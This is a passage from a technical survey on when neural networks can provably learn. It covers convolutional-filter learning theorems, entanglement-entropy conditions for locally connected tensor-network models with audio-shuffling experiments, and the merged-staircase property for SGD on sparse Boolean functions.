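Later proofs relied less on the Gaussian formula. In *When is a Convolutional Filter Easy To Learn?* (2017), Du, Lee and Tian showed that SGD can recover a single filter without Gaussian inputs if the patches of each input are similar enough to each other. In *Improved Learning of One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks with Overlaps* (2018), Du and Goel covered the case where both the filter and the output weights are unknown. They assume that the inputs are bounded and whitened (uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance), and that x and −x are equally likely. Labels again come from a teacher with one hidden layer.

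Symmetry lets the proof remove the nonlinearity. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, for any vectors u and b

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,u\cdot x)\,(b\cdot x)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(u\cdot x)(b\cdot x)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[|u\cdot x|\,(b\cdot x)].$$

The last term changes sign when x becomes −x, so it averages to zero. The ReLU network therefore has the same correlations with linear functions of the input as a linear network at half the scale. For a linear network with whitened inputs and separate patches, the average loss is the squared distance between the matrices waᵀ and w\*a\*ᵀ. After adding a term that keeps w and a at similar lengths, this loss has no bad local minima.

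To use this fact, Du and Goel have to modify gradient descent by leaving the derivative of the ReLU out of the updates. The first of three stages learns the output weights, up to sign, from the inputs that belong to only one patch. The second fixes these weights and learns the full filter once for each sign, and the third picks the result that does better on fresh examples. The error falls below any chosen ε with a polynomial number of examples and steps, so this theorem covers generalisation as well as optimisation.

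The stride must be greater than half the filter size. A filter of width 3 therefore needs a stride of at least 2, which rules out the common choice of 1.

### Images generated level by level

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018), in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, replaced the teacher network with assumptions about how images are generated. Their model first draws a label of +1 or −1, then a small image whose "pixels" are categories such as sky or grass. Each pixel expands into a patch of lower-level categories, such as edges or textures, and the process repeats until the last level, which consists of real numbers. Even a three-level toy version that generates digits can produce about 10⁵⁵ different images.

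The theorem requires much more than a hierarchy. Every category must expand into one of q equally likely patches, and no two categories may share a patch. If the learner could see the top-level image, predicting the label from it would have to be easy. There is also a condition on the *mean image* of each category c at every level, which has one entry for each position j:

$$u_c(j)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{position } j \text{ has category } c\}\,\big].$$

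An entry is positive if the category appears at that position more often in images with label +1. The mean images at each level must be linearly independent.

The algorithm builds a deep convolutional network one layer at a time, starting from the pixels:

1. Cluster the patches, and represent each cluster by a vector perpendicular to all the others.
2. Train a small linear network with two layers on these vectors to predict the label.
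3. Discard its top layer, keep the filters below, and repeat the process on their output.

After the last level, an ordinary classifier predicts the label. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the error falls below any chosen ε with high probability, though they analyze gradient steps that use the exact average loss and update only the lower layer of each small network.

The proof depends on how a gradient step changes a filter's response to a patch p from category c. If w holds the fixed random weights above that filter, the change is

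$$\Delta(\text{response to } p)=\frac{\eta}{q}\,\langle w,u_c\rangle .$$

The right side is the same for every patch of the category, so these patches stay close together. When two categories have different mean images, some filters have weights w that give the changes opposite signs, so the two categories' responses move apart. The next round of clustering can then recover the categories, which the learner never observes. The number of filters required grows as the smallest angle between mean images shrinks, and the number of steps grows as the shortest mean image gets shorter.

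The theorem excludes labels such as the parity of two random pixels in the top-level image. With that label, each category would be equally common at any given position under both label values, so all the mean images at that level would be zero and gradient steps would not separate the categories.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, although they acknowledge that the assumptions do not hold for it. They used two rounds of clustering and training, and did not use standard aids such as data augmentation for any of the networks. The table gives test accuracy for two choices of final classifier.

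| How the convolutional layers got their weights | Three-layer classifier | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| Layer-by-layer algorithm | 73.4% | 68.9% |
| Random weights, no training | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Clustering, with random projections instead of the gradient steps | 58.6% | 58.8% |

The drop of almost 15 points for the three-layer classifier, in the last row, is good evidence that the gradient steps help on real images, but it doesn't show that photographs follow the generative model. The tested version also differs from the one in the proof, since it uses overlapping patches, a different loss and a different optimiser.

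### A limited variety of patches

Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Learning of CNNs using Patch Based Features*, returned to labels from a convolutional network with one hidden layer, but made an assumption about patches that one can check on real images. They assumed that the patches have a modest *covering number* N₀, which is the number of small balls needed to contain them. This holds if the patches lie near a low-dimensional surface.

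The algorithm collects patches from unlabelled images, whitens them and clusters them into a dictionary. It then describes each patch of a labelled image by the nearest dictionary entries and trains a linear classifier on these descriptions. With a dictionary of size N₀ and a number of examples polynomial in N₀, 1/ε and 1/δ, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The covering number determines how large the dictionary must be for every new patch to have a similar entry. A filter responds almost equally to similar patches, so a linear classifier can approximate the labelling network by giving each entry a suitable weight.

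Kiani and colleagues' interpolation theorem for manifolds also relies on coverage, but of whole inputs. Covering patches takes far fewer balls. If 1,000 balls cover the patches and each image has 64 patches, covering all combinations could take 1,000⁶⁴ = 10¹⁹² balls, whereas the dictionary still needs only 1,000 entries.

Brutzkus and colleagues found that patches from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, do cluster. On CIFAR-10, the analysed algorithm was more accurate than an ordinary convolutional network with one hidden layer. The results improved further when a version with a new patch description was applied layer by layer. Adding layers did not help the version with the older description, which records only the nearest entries.

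The abstract of *Efficient Learning of CNNs using Patch Based Features* (2022) describes the assumptions as necessary and sufficient for the paper's results. The paper is therefore another exception to Alexander and colleagues' complaint about earlier conditions. But an assumption that is necessary for one algorithm's guarantee may not be necessary for learning, since another algorithm might succeed without it.

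### How the conditions become restrictive

| Source | Inputs | Source of the labels | Training procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brutzkus and Globerson | Gaussian, separate patches | one-filter teacher, averaged output | gradient descent |
| Du and colleagues | Gaussian, separate patches | one-filter teacher, weighted output | gradient descent with normalisation and four starts |
| Du and Goel | symmetric, whitened, limited overlap | one-filter teacher, weighted output | altered updates in three stages |
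| Malach and Shalev-Shwartz | images from a hierarchy | top of the hierarchy | clustering and gradient steps, layer by layer |
| Brutzkus and colleagues | patches with a small covering number | network with one hidden layer | clustering, then a linear classifier |

The Gaussian inputs have no local structure. Their coordinates are independent, so shuffling them leaves the distribution unchanged, whereas shuffling a photograph's pixels makes it unrecognisable. The only locality in these theorems is in the labels, which a convolutional teacher produced, so the theorems cannot explain why convolution suits photographs. Du and Goel's condition is broader but still unnatural, because it makes neighbouring pixels uncorrelated and an image exactly as likely as its negative.

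When a teacher network labels the data, the learner can be given an architecture that is known to fit the task. In the first three rows, the learner has exactly the right form, with one filter of the right size. There is no reason to think that such a network, which responds to a single pattern, could tell cats from dogs.

Changing the algorithm has a different drawback. The last three theorems show that an efficient procedure can learn the data, but they don't establish whether ordinary training of the whole network can.

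Most of these restrictions exist to simplify a calculation. Gaussian inputs give the loss a closed form, symmetry cancels the nonlinear part of the ReLU, and perpendicular patch vectors let the response to each patch change independently. The proofs fail without such conditions, but training may still work, as it did for overlapping filters with restarts and for the layer-by-layer algorithm on CIFAR-10. These conditions are therefore a poor guide to which data are unsuitable.

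Later results each removed some of these restrictions, but not all. The merged-staircase theorem of 2022 covers SGD on targets that need not come from a teacher with the learner's architecture, but it assumes that the inputs are independent random bits. Researchers have since trained ordinary deep networks, without a clustering step, on the Random Hierarchy Model, which also generates data level by level. Alexander and colleagues' entanglement condition requires neither a teacher nor a particular input distribution, but it guarantees only that good weights exist.

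The early theorems also do not compare convolutional networks with other architectures. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) argues that earlier work on hierarchy and local structure, including Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's, does not explain why convolutional networks outperform fully connected ones. It therefore studies how convolutional networks gain a computational advantage from local structure in the data.

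## Entanglement between groups of features

The expressiveness condition that Alexander and colleagues proved limits how strongly certain groups of features may depend on the rest. They measure this dependence with entanglement entropy, a formula from quantum physics. *Entanglement Entropy of Target Functions for Image Classification and Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) had already pointed out that the formula applies to ordinary functions of images, and argued that in image classification a pixel is entangled only with nearby pixels, which would explain why local connections are enough. Alexander and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem with explicit bounds.

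### A network written as one large tensor

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a vector is a tensor with one index and a matrix is a tensor with two. The theory represents each feature i by a short vector xᵢ. A binary feature can have a *one-hot* code, for example (1, 0) for +1 and (0, 1) for −1. The outer product x₁ ⊗ … ⊗ x_d is a tensor with d indices that contains every product of one entry from each vector. With one-hot codes, its only nonzero entry is a 1 at the position given by the input's feature values.

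The networks in the theorem compute

$$f(x)=\langle W,\;x_1\otimes x_2\otimes\cdots\otimes x_d\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the results added up. For one-hot binary features, W is simply a table with one output for every possible input, so some W gives any function at all. But with 2,048 features the table has 2²⁰⁴⁸ entries, far too many to store.

A *tensor network* replaces one large tensor by many small ones that share indices. Summing over the shared indices, an operation called contraction, recovers the large tensor. Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*, review the common designs and call the size of a shared index the bond dimension. Alexander and colleagues use a binary tree. Its leaves are the features in their given order, and each node merges two neighbouring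 blocks. If vectors a and b describe the two blocks, the node computes a vector c for the merged block:

$$c_k=\sum_{i,j}T_{kij}\,a_i\,b_j,\qquad k=1,\dots,R.$$

T holds the node's weights, and R is both the bond dimension and the width of the network. The root outputs a single number. With 2,048 binary features and R = 10, the tree needs only about 1.06 million weights.

When computed from the leaves upwards, this tree is a neural network with *local connections*, since each unit receives input from only two adjacent blocks. Unlike an ordinary convolutional network, it uses multiplication instead of the ReLU and has separate weights at each position instead of a shared filter. *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (2017) had already written a multiplicative type of convolutional network as a tensor network and related the number of channels in its layers to the dependence it can model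 between groups of inputs.

### Entanglement across a cut

Dividing the features into a group K and the rest turns any tensor with d indices, one for each feature, into a matrix. The matrix has one row for each combination of values in K and one column for each combination outside it. If only one of its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … is nonzero, the matrix is a column times a row, and the two groups do not interact. If r are nonzero, the matrix has rank r and is a sum of r such products.

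Entanglement is the entropy of the squared singular values after rescaling them to add up to 1:

$$S_K=-\sum_i\rho_i\ln\rho_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

It is zero for a matrix of rank one and reaches ln r when r singular values are equal and the others vanish.

Two fair bits are enough for an example. Suppose the label is +1 only if both bits are +1. Up to a constant, the table of labels is

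$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has two equal singular values and so an entanglement of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the largest possible for a table of this size. If the label is the product of the bits, the second row is (−1, 1) instead. It is then a multiple of the first row, and the entanglement is zero. Entanglement therefore does not measure how complicated a rule is in any everyday sense.

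The theorem needs only the cuts that separate one branch of the tree from the rest, which Alexander and colleagues call *canonical partitions*. With d features there are 2d − 3 of them. Eight features give 13: one separates features 1–4 from 5–8, four separate an adjacent pair such as {3, 4} from the other six, and eight separate a single feature from the rest. Features 4 and 5 are neighbours, but the tree joins them only at the root, so a strong interaction between them counts toward the entanglement across the middle cut.

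### Why the loss depends on one tensor

Alexander and colleagues consider labels of +1 and −1 and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which support vector machines use. They limit the length of W, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If W and the outer product of the inputs both have length at most 1, then y f(x) is never more than 1, and the loss is just 1 − y f(x). Its average over the data is

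$$\mathbb{E}[1-y f(x)]=1-\langle W,\mathcal{D}\rangle,\qquad \mathcal{D}=\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot x_1\otimes\cdots\otimes x_d\,].$$

The loss depends on the distribution only through 𝒟, the *data tensor*. Among all W of length 1, the loss is lowest at W = 𝒟/‖𝒟‖, where it equals 1 − ‖𝒟‖. If another W of length 1 is at a distance ε from this optimum, its loss is higher by exactly ‖𝒟‖ε²/2. The loss is therefore close to its minimum exactly when W is close to the normalised data tensor.

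Such a fit can also guarantee accuracy. With uniform bits, one-hot codes and a fixed target function, every entry of the normalised data tensor is the target's value times 2^(−d/2). Each wrong sign in the network's output adds at least 2^(−d) to its squared distance from the tensor. A network within ε of the tensor therefore mislabels at most a fraction ε² of inputs, or 1% for ε = 0.1.

### The condition in both directions

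Suppose a network of width R comes within a small distance ε of the normalised data tensor. Then every canonical partition K must satisfy

$$S_K\le\ln R+2\varepsilon\ln N_K+2\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where N_K is the number of rows or columns in the matrix for K, whichever is smaller. If a single canonical partition exceeds this bound, no setting of the weights comes within ε. Conversely, some setting comes within ε if every canonical partition satisfies

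$$S_K\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8d-12}\ln R.$$

The necessary condition holds because every canonical partition cuts one shared index of size R. The network's tensor therefore has rank at most R across the cut, so its entanglement is at most ln R. The other two terms bound how much the entanglement can differ between two tensors a distance ε apart.

The sufficient condition comes from discarding small singular values. When the ρᵢ are sorted from largest to smallest, all values after the first R are below 1/R, so each contributes more than ρᵢ ln R to the entropy, and together they make up at most S_K/ln R of the total. Dropping these values at each of the 2d − 3 cuts gives a tree of width R whose squared error is at most the sum of all the values dropped. Rescaling the result to length 1 can at most double the distance, which multiplies the squared error by at most 4 and gives the factor 4(2d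 − 3) = 8d − 12.

With 2,048 binary features, R = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 35 million. The sufficient condition requires entanglement below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at every cut, while the necessary condition only requires it to be below about 150 at the middle cut, where the maximum possible value is 710. The theorem does not determine whether the network can fit data with entanglement between these bounds.

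Alexander and colleagues discuss this gap in an appendix. A smaller ε does not close it, since the necessary bound then approaches ln R while the sufficient one goes to zero. A sharper proof could not remove it entirely either, because entropy does not determine how well R singular values approximate a matrix. If a cut has 1,000 equal singular values, its entanglement is 6.9 and width 1,000 captures it exactly. If instead one squared singular value makes up 96% of the total and a million equal ones share the remaining 4%, the entanglement is only about 0.72, but width 1,000 misses almost all of the 4% and leaves a distance of 0.2. The gap matters less when the singular values fall off quickly, because a modest width then captures nearly everything. The fit is exact when no canonical cut has more than R nonzero singular values.

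### Copied bits in two orders

A distribution with 32 binary features shows how much the order can matter. Draw 16 fair bits, let each appear twice in the input, and let the label be the product of the 16 distinct bits. The data tensor is then an outer product of 16 identical pieces, one for each pair of copies:

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each piece has two equal singular values. If the first half of the input holds one copy of every bit and the second half holds the other, the middle cut splits all 16 pairs. Their contributions add up to 16 ln 2 ≈ 11.1, and the matrix has 2¹⁶ equal singular values, so an exact fit needs width 65,536. With ε = 0.1, the required width falls only to about 64,900, because the network still has to capture 99% of the total.

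If the copies are adjacent instead, the middle cut splits no pair and has zero entanglement. Only the cuts that isolate a single feature have nonzero entanglement, equal to ln 2 for each cut, and a network of width 2 fits the tensor exactly.

The theorem correctly predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. For the split order and ε = 0.1, the necessary condition rules out widths below about 2,900. For the adjacent order, the sufficient condition guarantees a fit only when ln R exceeds about 16,900, although a width of 2 is enough.

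### Classifying without fitting the tensor

The split order also shows that the "necessary" condition is not required for accurate classification. A network of width 1 can label every input correctly by multiplying the first 16 features and ignoring the others, even though it is about as far from the normalised data tensor as an unrelated tensor would be.

This happens because the length of W is limited. The best W of length 1 gives outputs of ±1/256. The width-1 network, rescaled to length 1, gives outputs of ±1/65,536, with the right sign but a much smaller margin. The smaller margin increases the hinge loss but doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on the sign. High entanglement therefore rules out a near-optimal loss under this objective, but not accurate classification.

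In *Entanglement and Tensor Networks for Supervised Image Classification*, Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020) encoded the images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as outer products and added up the encoded images of each digit. With two classes, the data tensor of a training set is the difference between two such sums, divided by the number of examples. The researchers found that the singular values between the top and bottom halves of the images were almost equal. Fitting the sum for one digit would therefore take a bond dimension of about 6,000, roughly the number of training images of that digit. Yet an earlier tensor network, arranged as a chain instead of a tree, had reached 99.03% test accuracy with a bond dimension of 120, so it must have learned something quite different from the sum.

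Martyn and colleagues also trained networks that allow entanglement only inside small blocks of pixels. With blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, training accuracy was 99.97% and test accuracy was 94.7%. Even with blocks of a single pixel, which allow no entanglement, test accuracy was 91.1%. They suggest that image classification may not need large amounts of entanglement or long-range entanglement. Their work predates the theorem by three years and doesn't contradict it, but it makes the theorem's standard for accurate prediction look too strict for images.

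### Parity has no entanglement

Training can also fail on a distribution that passes the test at every cut. One example is d uniform bits with one-hot codes, labelled by the parity of a subset S. Because the bits are independent and the label is a product, the data tensor is an outer product of d vectors, with ½(1, −1) for each bit in S and ½(1, 1) for each of the others. Every cut therefore has rank one and zero entanglement, for any S and any feature order. A network of width 1 expresses the parity exactly.

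Gradient training still fails on large random parities because the gradient carries almost no information about which subset of bits determines the parity. The earlier argument for this also applies to the tree, so low entanglement guarantees only that the network can express the function.

Alexander and colleagues also bound how many examples it takes for the data tensor of a training set to resemble that of the whole distribution, and their bound grows as ‖𝒟‖ shrinks. The average of n outer products of length 1 has a random error of about 1/√n. To get the direction of 𝒟 right to within γ, the error must be below γ‖𝒟‖, so

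$$n\approx\frac{1}{\gamma^2\|\mathcal{D}\|^2}.$$

Each of the d vectors in the parity tensor has length 1/√2, so ‖𝒟‖ = 2^(−d/2) and n ≈ 2^d/γ². For d = 30 bits and γ = 0.1, n is about 10¹¹ examples.

Neither the entanglement nor the length of the data tensor explains why parity is hard to learn. On uniform bits with one-hot codes, every target function has a data tensor of length 2^(−d/2), and the label that copies the first bit has zero entanglement, just as parity does. The theory therefore assigns the same values to a rule that almost any network learns at once and a rule that gradient training cannot find. The difference must come from another property of the target, one that affects the early gradients.

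### What happens when audio is shuffled

The data tensor of real recordings is far too large to write down, but Alexander and colleagues can compute its entanglement from a sample, using a method that builds on Martyn and colleagues' work. The inner product of two outer products is the product of the inner products of their features:

$$\langle x_1\otimes\cdots\otimes x_d,\;x'_1\otimes\cdots\otimes x'_d\rangle=\prod_{i=1}^d\langle x_i,x'_i\rangle.$$

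The singular values for a cut can be computed from two tables, one for each side, that list these numbers for all pairs of examples. With n examples, each table is n × n, however many features there are.

Their main experiment used Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of spoken words. They swapped the positions of randomly chosen features, applying the same swaps to every recording, and gradually increased the number of swaps. The swaps are reversible, so no information is lost. With more swaps, the average entanglement across canonical partitions rose and the test accuracy of locally connected networks fell. The networks included a convolutional network, the recurrent-style sequence model S4, and a model with local self-attention, in which each position draws only on positions near it. All of them use ordinary nonlinear functions, so the trend extends beyond the multiplicative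 network in the theorem.

The experiment supports the direction of the relationship more than the theorem's thresholds. A sample of n examples gives a sum of n outer products, whose entanglement can't exceed ln n. Alexander and colleagues used batches of 500, so they couldn't measure a value above 6.2. A tensor network of width 500 can fit any such sum exactly, so these measurements couldn't show that a network of that width is too small. When Martyn and colleagues split each MNIST image in half, the entanglement between the halves was close to the ln n limit and kept rising as they added images.

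Swapping features changes the entanglement, but it also destroys the smoothness of the sound wave and the repetition of similar patterns at different times. One would expect accuracy to fall given the theorem, but one could also predict this from other measures of local structure.

### Rearranging features to lower entanglement

If a bad order raises entanglement, a better order should make the data more suitable. The ideal procedure would divide the features into two equal groups with as little entanglement between them as possible, then divide each group the same way until only single features remain. The resulting sequence is the new order. But even 100 features can be halved in about 10²⁹ ways, and each would need its own entanglement calculation.

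Alexander and colleagues therefore substitute correlation for entanglement. They treat each feature as a point in a graph and connect every two points with a weight equal to the correlation between the features. Finding the best division is then a known problem called the minimum balanced cut, which is to split the points into equal halves with the smallest total weight between them. Solving it exactly is too slow for large graphs, but good approximate methods exist.

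This works perfectly on the copied bits. Only copies of the same bit are correlated, so a cut that separates no copies of the same bit has zero weight, and the recursion ends with all copies side by side. The substitution fails when features interact only through the label. In the earlier example where the label is +1 only if both bits are +1, the bits are independent, so their correlation is zero even though their entanglement is as large as it can be.

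The table shows test accuracy, in percent, on Speech Commands with the features in their original order, after a random permutation, and after the algorithm rearranged the permuted features. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that the rearrangement recovered.

| Model | Original | Permuted | Rearranged | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 59.8 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 23% |
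| S4 | 69.6 | 9.4 | 30.1 | 34% |
| Local self-attention | 48.1 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 13% |

Accuracy roughly tripled for the first two models, so the algorithm does find useful structure, but most of the accuracy loss remains. The algorithm's approximations may account for part of this. Canonical entanglement also doesn't depend on the order of the two halves of a branch, which matters for these models. Swapping the halves leaves every canonical partition unchanged, so with 2,048 features, 2²⁰⁴⁷ orders have identical entanglement at every canonical cut. In most of them, some stretches of sound run backwards or out of sequence. The tree in the theorem has separate weights at every position and can adapt to any of these orders. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so it benefits only if a pattern looks the same wherever it occurs.

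Weight sharing can by itself greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a signal of p pixels can appear in any one of k patches. They prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, a convolutional network can learn the task from about k + p examples, while a network with the same local connections but no weight sharing needs at least kp. With 100 patches of 100 pixels, that is 200 examples against 10,000. Entanglement describes the benefit of local connections but not that of weight sharing.

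Tabular data are a more natural use for the algorithm, because the columns of a table often have no meaningful order. Alexander and colleagues report that rearranging the columns of several such data sets improved the accuracy of locally connected networks. They also give results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Its trees test one feature at a time, so the order of the columns doesn't affect it. An accuracy gain from reordering supports the theory, but the network is useful on tables only if it is also competitive with methods such as XGBoost.

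Others have since used similar ideas to match a tensor network to its data. *Tensor tree learns hidden relational structures in data to construct generative models* (2024) reconnects the branches of the tree, rather than rearranging the features, to reduce the mutual information that has to pass through each shared index. *Multivariate quantum state preparation with optimized tensor networks* (2026) splits variables recursively by their pairwise dependence, much like the rearrangement algorithm, but to prepare states on a quantum computer. In particle physics, *Towards Tensor Network Models for Low-Latency Jet Tagging on FPGAs* (2026) reorders the features of a classifier so that highly correlated ones are close together, because distant correlations would require a larger bond dimension. All three rely on the link between dependence and width, but none narrows the gap between the two bounds.

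### Long-range dependence and text

Distant features can jointly affect the label even when entanglement across the middle cut is low. With uniform one-hot bits, a label that depends on only k of them has a matrix of rank at most 2^(k/2) at every cut, because one side always holds at most half of the k bits. For k = 6 the rank is at most 8, even if the six bits are spread over thousands of positions. Consistent with this, Wang and Wu prove that ordinary deep convolutional networks can learn functions of a few inputs, however far apart, from a number of examples that grows only like the square of log d, up to smaller factors. Their bound is on the number of examples and doesn't establish that gradient descent finds the function. Locally connected networks have difficulty when there are many separate long-range dependencies, as with the 16 split pairs.

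Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a polynomial nonlinearity and a two-class objective, and that they have not extended it to text. The rearrangement method also does not fit text well. Unlike a table column, which means the same thing in every row, the tenth word of one sentence has no particular relation to the tenth word of another, so no fixed reordering can bring related words together.

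For text, *L²M* (2025) derives a similar necessary condition from mutual information, which measures how much one part of a passage reveals about the other. The mutual information between the two halves of a passage grows as a power of the passage's length. A language model must store everything it uses from the first half in a state, and the size of that state limits how much of this dependence the model can capture. The state must therefore grow at least as fast as the mutual information. Like the bound of ln R on a tree's entanglement, this condition limits what a model can represent, however it is trained.

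## Functions of a few binary inputs

*The merged-staircase property* gives a condition that, unlike low entanglement, reflects how much information the early gradients contain about which inputs matter. The condition applies to *sparse* functions, which depend on only P of the d inputs. P stays fixed while d grows, and the learner is not told which inputs are relevant. The label is h(z) for some function h, where z = (z₁, …, z_P) is the vector of relevant inputs.

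### Writing a function as a sum of products

Every function of P bits that each equal +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those bits:

$$h(z)=\sum_{S}\hat h(S)\prod_{i\in S}z_i,\qquad \hat h(S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[h(z)\prod_{i\in S}z_i\Big].$$

The sum runs over all subsets S of the P inputs. Each product is a *Fourier–Walsh term*, the parity of the inputs in S, and its coefficient is the correlation between that parity and the function. For example, the label that is +1 when two bits are both +1, and −1 otherwise, equals ½(−1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂).

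Different parities are uncorrelated, so a predictor's average squared error is the sum of the squared differences between its coefficients and the target's. If a term has coefficient 1 in the target and 0 in the network, the error is at least 1, however well the network fits the other terms.

### The merged-staircase property

A function has the merged-staircase property if you can order its terms with nonzero coefficients so that each term adds at most one new input. The table applies this test to the paper's examples, with the terms in the best order.

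| Function | New inputs added by each term | Property holds |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1, 1, 1 | yes |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | yes |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | yes |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 2 | no |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 2, 1 | no |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | no |

A function can have a high degree and still satisfy the property. The third function contains a product of four inputs, but each of them already appears in a single-input term.

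### How training finds one input after another

The starting weight on each input has a size of about 1/√d, which approaches zero as d grows, so the analysis starts the weights on the relevant inputs at exactly zero. Consider one hidden unit with activation σ, output weight a and weights u₁, …, u_P on the relevant inputs. Leaving out the irrelevant inputs and the network's own output, gradient descent changes uᵢ at the rate

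$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=a\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(z)\,\sigma'(u\cdot z)\,z_i\big].$$

When all the weights are zero, σ′ is constant and the rate is aσ′(0) times the coefficient of zᵢ, so only inputs that appear alone in a term receive a gradient.

For h = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, training then proceeds as follows:

1. The weight u₁ grows at the rate aσ′(0), while u₂ and u₃ stay at zero.
2. Once u₁ is nonzero, σ′(u₁z₁) is approximately σ′(0) + σ″(0)u₁z₁. The factor z₁ cancels the z₁ in the term z₁z₂, because z₁² = 1, and u₂ starts to grow at the rate aσ″(0)u₁.
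3. Once u₁ and u₂ are both nonzero, the expansion of σ′ also contains σ‴(0)u₁u₂z₁z₂. This cancels the first two factors of z₁z₂z₃, so u₃ grows at the rate aσ‴(0)u₁u₂.

Early in training, u₁ is therefore proportional to the time t, u₂ to t² and u₃ to t⁴.

For h = z₁z₂z₃, this sequence never starts. The gradient for u₁ is proportional to the average of z₂z₃, which is zero, and the same holds for the other two weights. For h = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the sequence stops after u₁ grows, because u₂ receives a gradient only if u₃ is already nonzero, and vice versa. The network learns z₁, but its error remains at least 1.

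### What the theorem says

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of R units and a smooth, bounded activation:

$$f(x)=\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Dividing by R is called *mean-field scaling*. It makes each unit's contribution so small that the weights must move substantially to change the output, so the network has to learn features rather than rely on its random initial ones. Training uses one-pass SGD on the squared loss, and the inputs are uniformly random bits.

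A function h counts as learnable if, for every ε > 0, there is a constant C such that, for all large enough d, Cd examples and C hidden units are enough to reach a test error of at most ε with probability at least 9/10. C can depend on ε and h but not on d. The user may tune the activation, batch size and step sizes to h, within fixed limits, but the same settings must work whichever inputs are relevant. The definition uses the error on new examples, so it covers both optimisation and generalisation.

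No function without the merged-staircase property is learnable in this sense. Conversely, for any set of terms with the property, almost every choice of nonzero coefficients gives a learnable function. The proof of the second result covers training the hidden layer first and then the output weights. It uses an activation that equals (1 + x)^m near zero with m = 2^(8P), which is about 17 million for P = 3, although the paper partly extends the proof to other smooth activations. For simple staircases of the form z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁⋯z_P, the theorem allows any nonzero coefficients and any sufficiently smooth activation whose value and first P derivatives at zero are all nonzero.

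To prove necessity, the paper replaces SGD with a limiting process that does not depend on d. A distribution over units replaces the finite network, and a continuous flow replaces the small steps. The weighted sum of the many irrelevant inputs behaves like Gaussian noise, so its effect on a unit depends only on the noise strength. Each unit has P + 2 parameters: its output weight, its P weights on relevant inputs, and the noise strength. The paper proves that SGD stays close to this *dimension-free dynamics* as long as the number of examples is of order d. A function is therefore learnable with order d examples exactly when the limiting process, started with zero weights on the relevant inputs, can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

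Now consider the inputs that no sequence of one-input steps can reach, and let M(t) be the largest weight on any of them at time t. The paper shows that these weights change at a rate of at most

$$K(1+t)^2\,M(t)$$

for some constant K. Since M starts at zero, it stays at zero. The network misses every term that contains one of these inputs, and its error is at least the sum of those terms' squared coefficients.

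This argument rules out learning with on the order of d examples, but not with more. For any finite d, the starting weights are small but nonzero, and longer training can move them away from the region where the gradients vanish.

### What "nearly sufficient" leaves out

Some functions have the property but are too symmetric to learn in this way. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ stays the same if we swap inputs 1 and 2 and also swap inputs 3 and 4. Training preserves this symmetry, so every unit keeps equal weights on inputs 1 and 2. The network therefore gives z₁z₃ and z₂z₃ the same coefficient, but the target contains z₁z₃ and not z₂z₃.

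A symmetric function can still be learnable, as z₁ + z₂ is. In a simulation of the limiting process, training failed on z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ but succeeded on z₁ + 0.99z₂ + 1.01z₃ + z₁z₂z₃.

A theorem about almost all coefficients does not establish a result for any particular function, and simple rules tend to have special coefficients. The majority vote of three bits, ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂z₃), has the merged-staircase property, but it is symmetric, so it is among the functions that the theorem leaves undecided. The paper states that symmetric functions arise naturally in applications and that exactly which of them fail remains to be worked out.

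### Learning with fixed features

A *linear method* fixes its features without using the labels and trains only the weights that combine them. Kernel methods work this way, and so do very wide networks under a different scaling, in which the hidden features barely change. To learn a sparse target of degree k whichever inputs are relevant, any linear method needs order d^k examples and order d^k features. It therefore needs order d³ examples for both z₁z₂z₃ and the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, while a network trained with SGD learns the staircase from order d examples.

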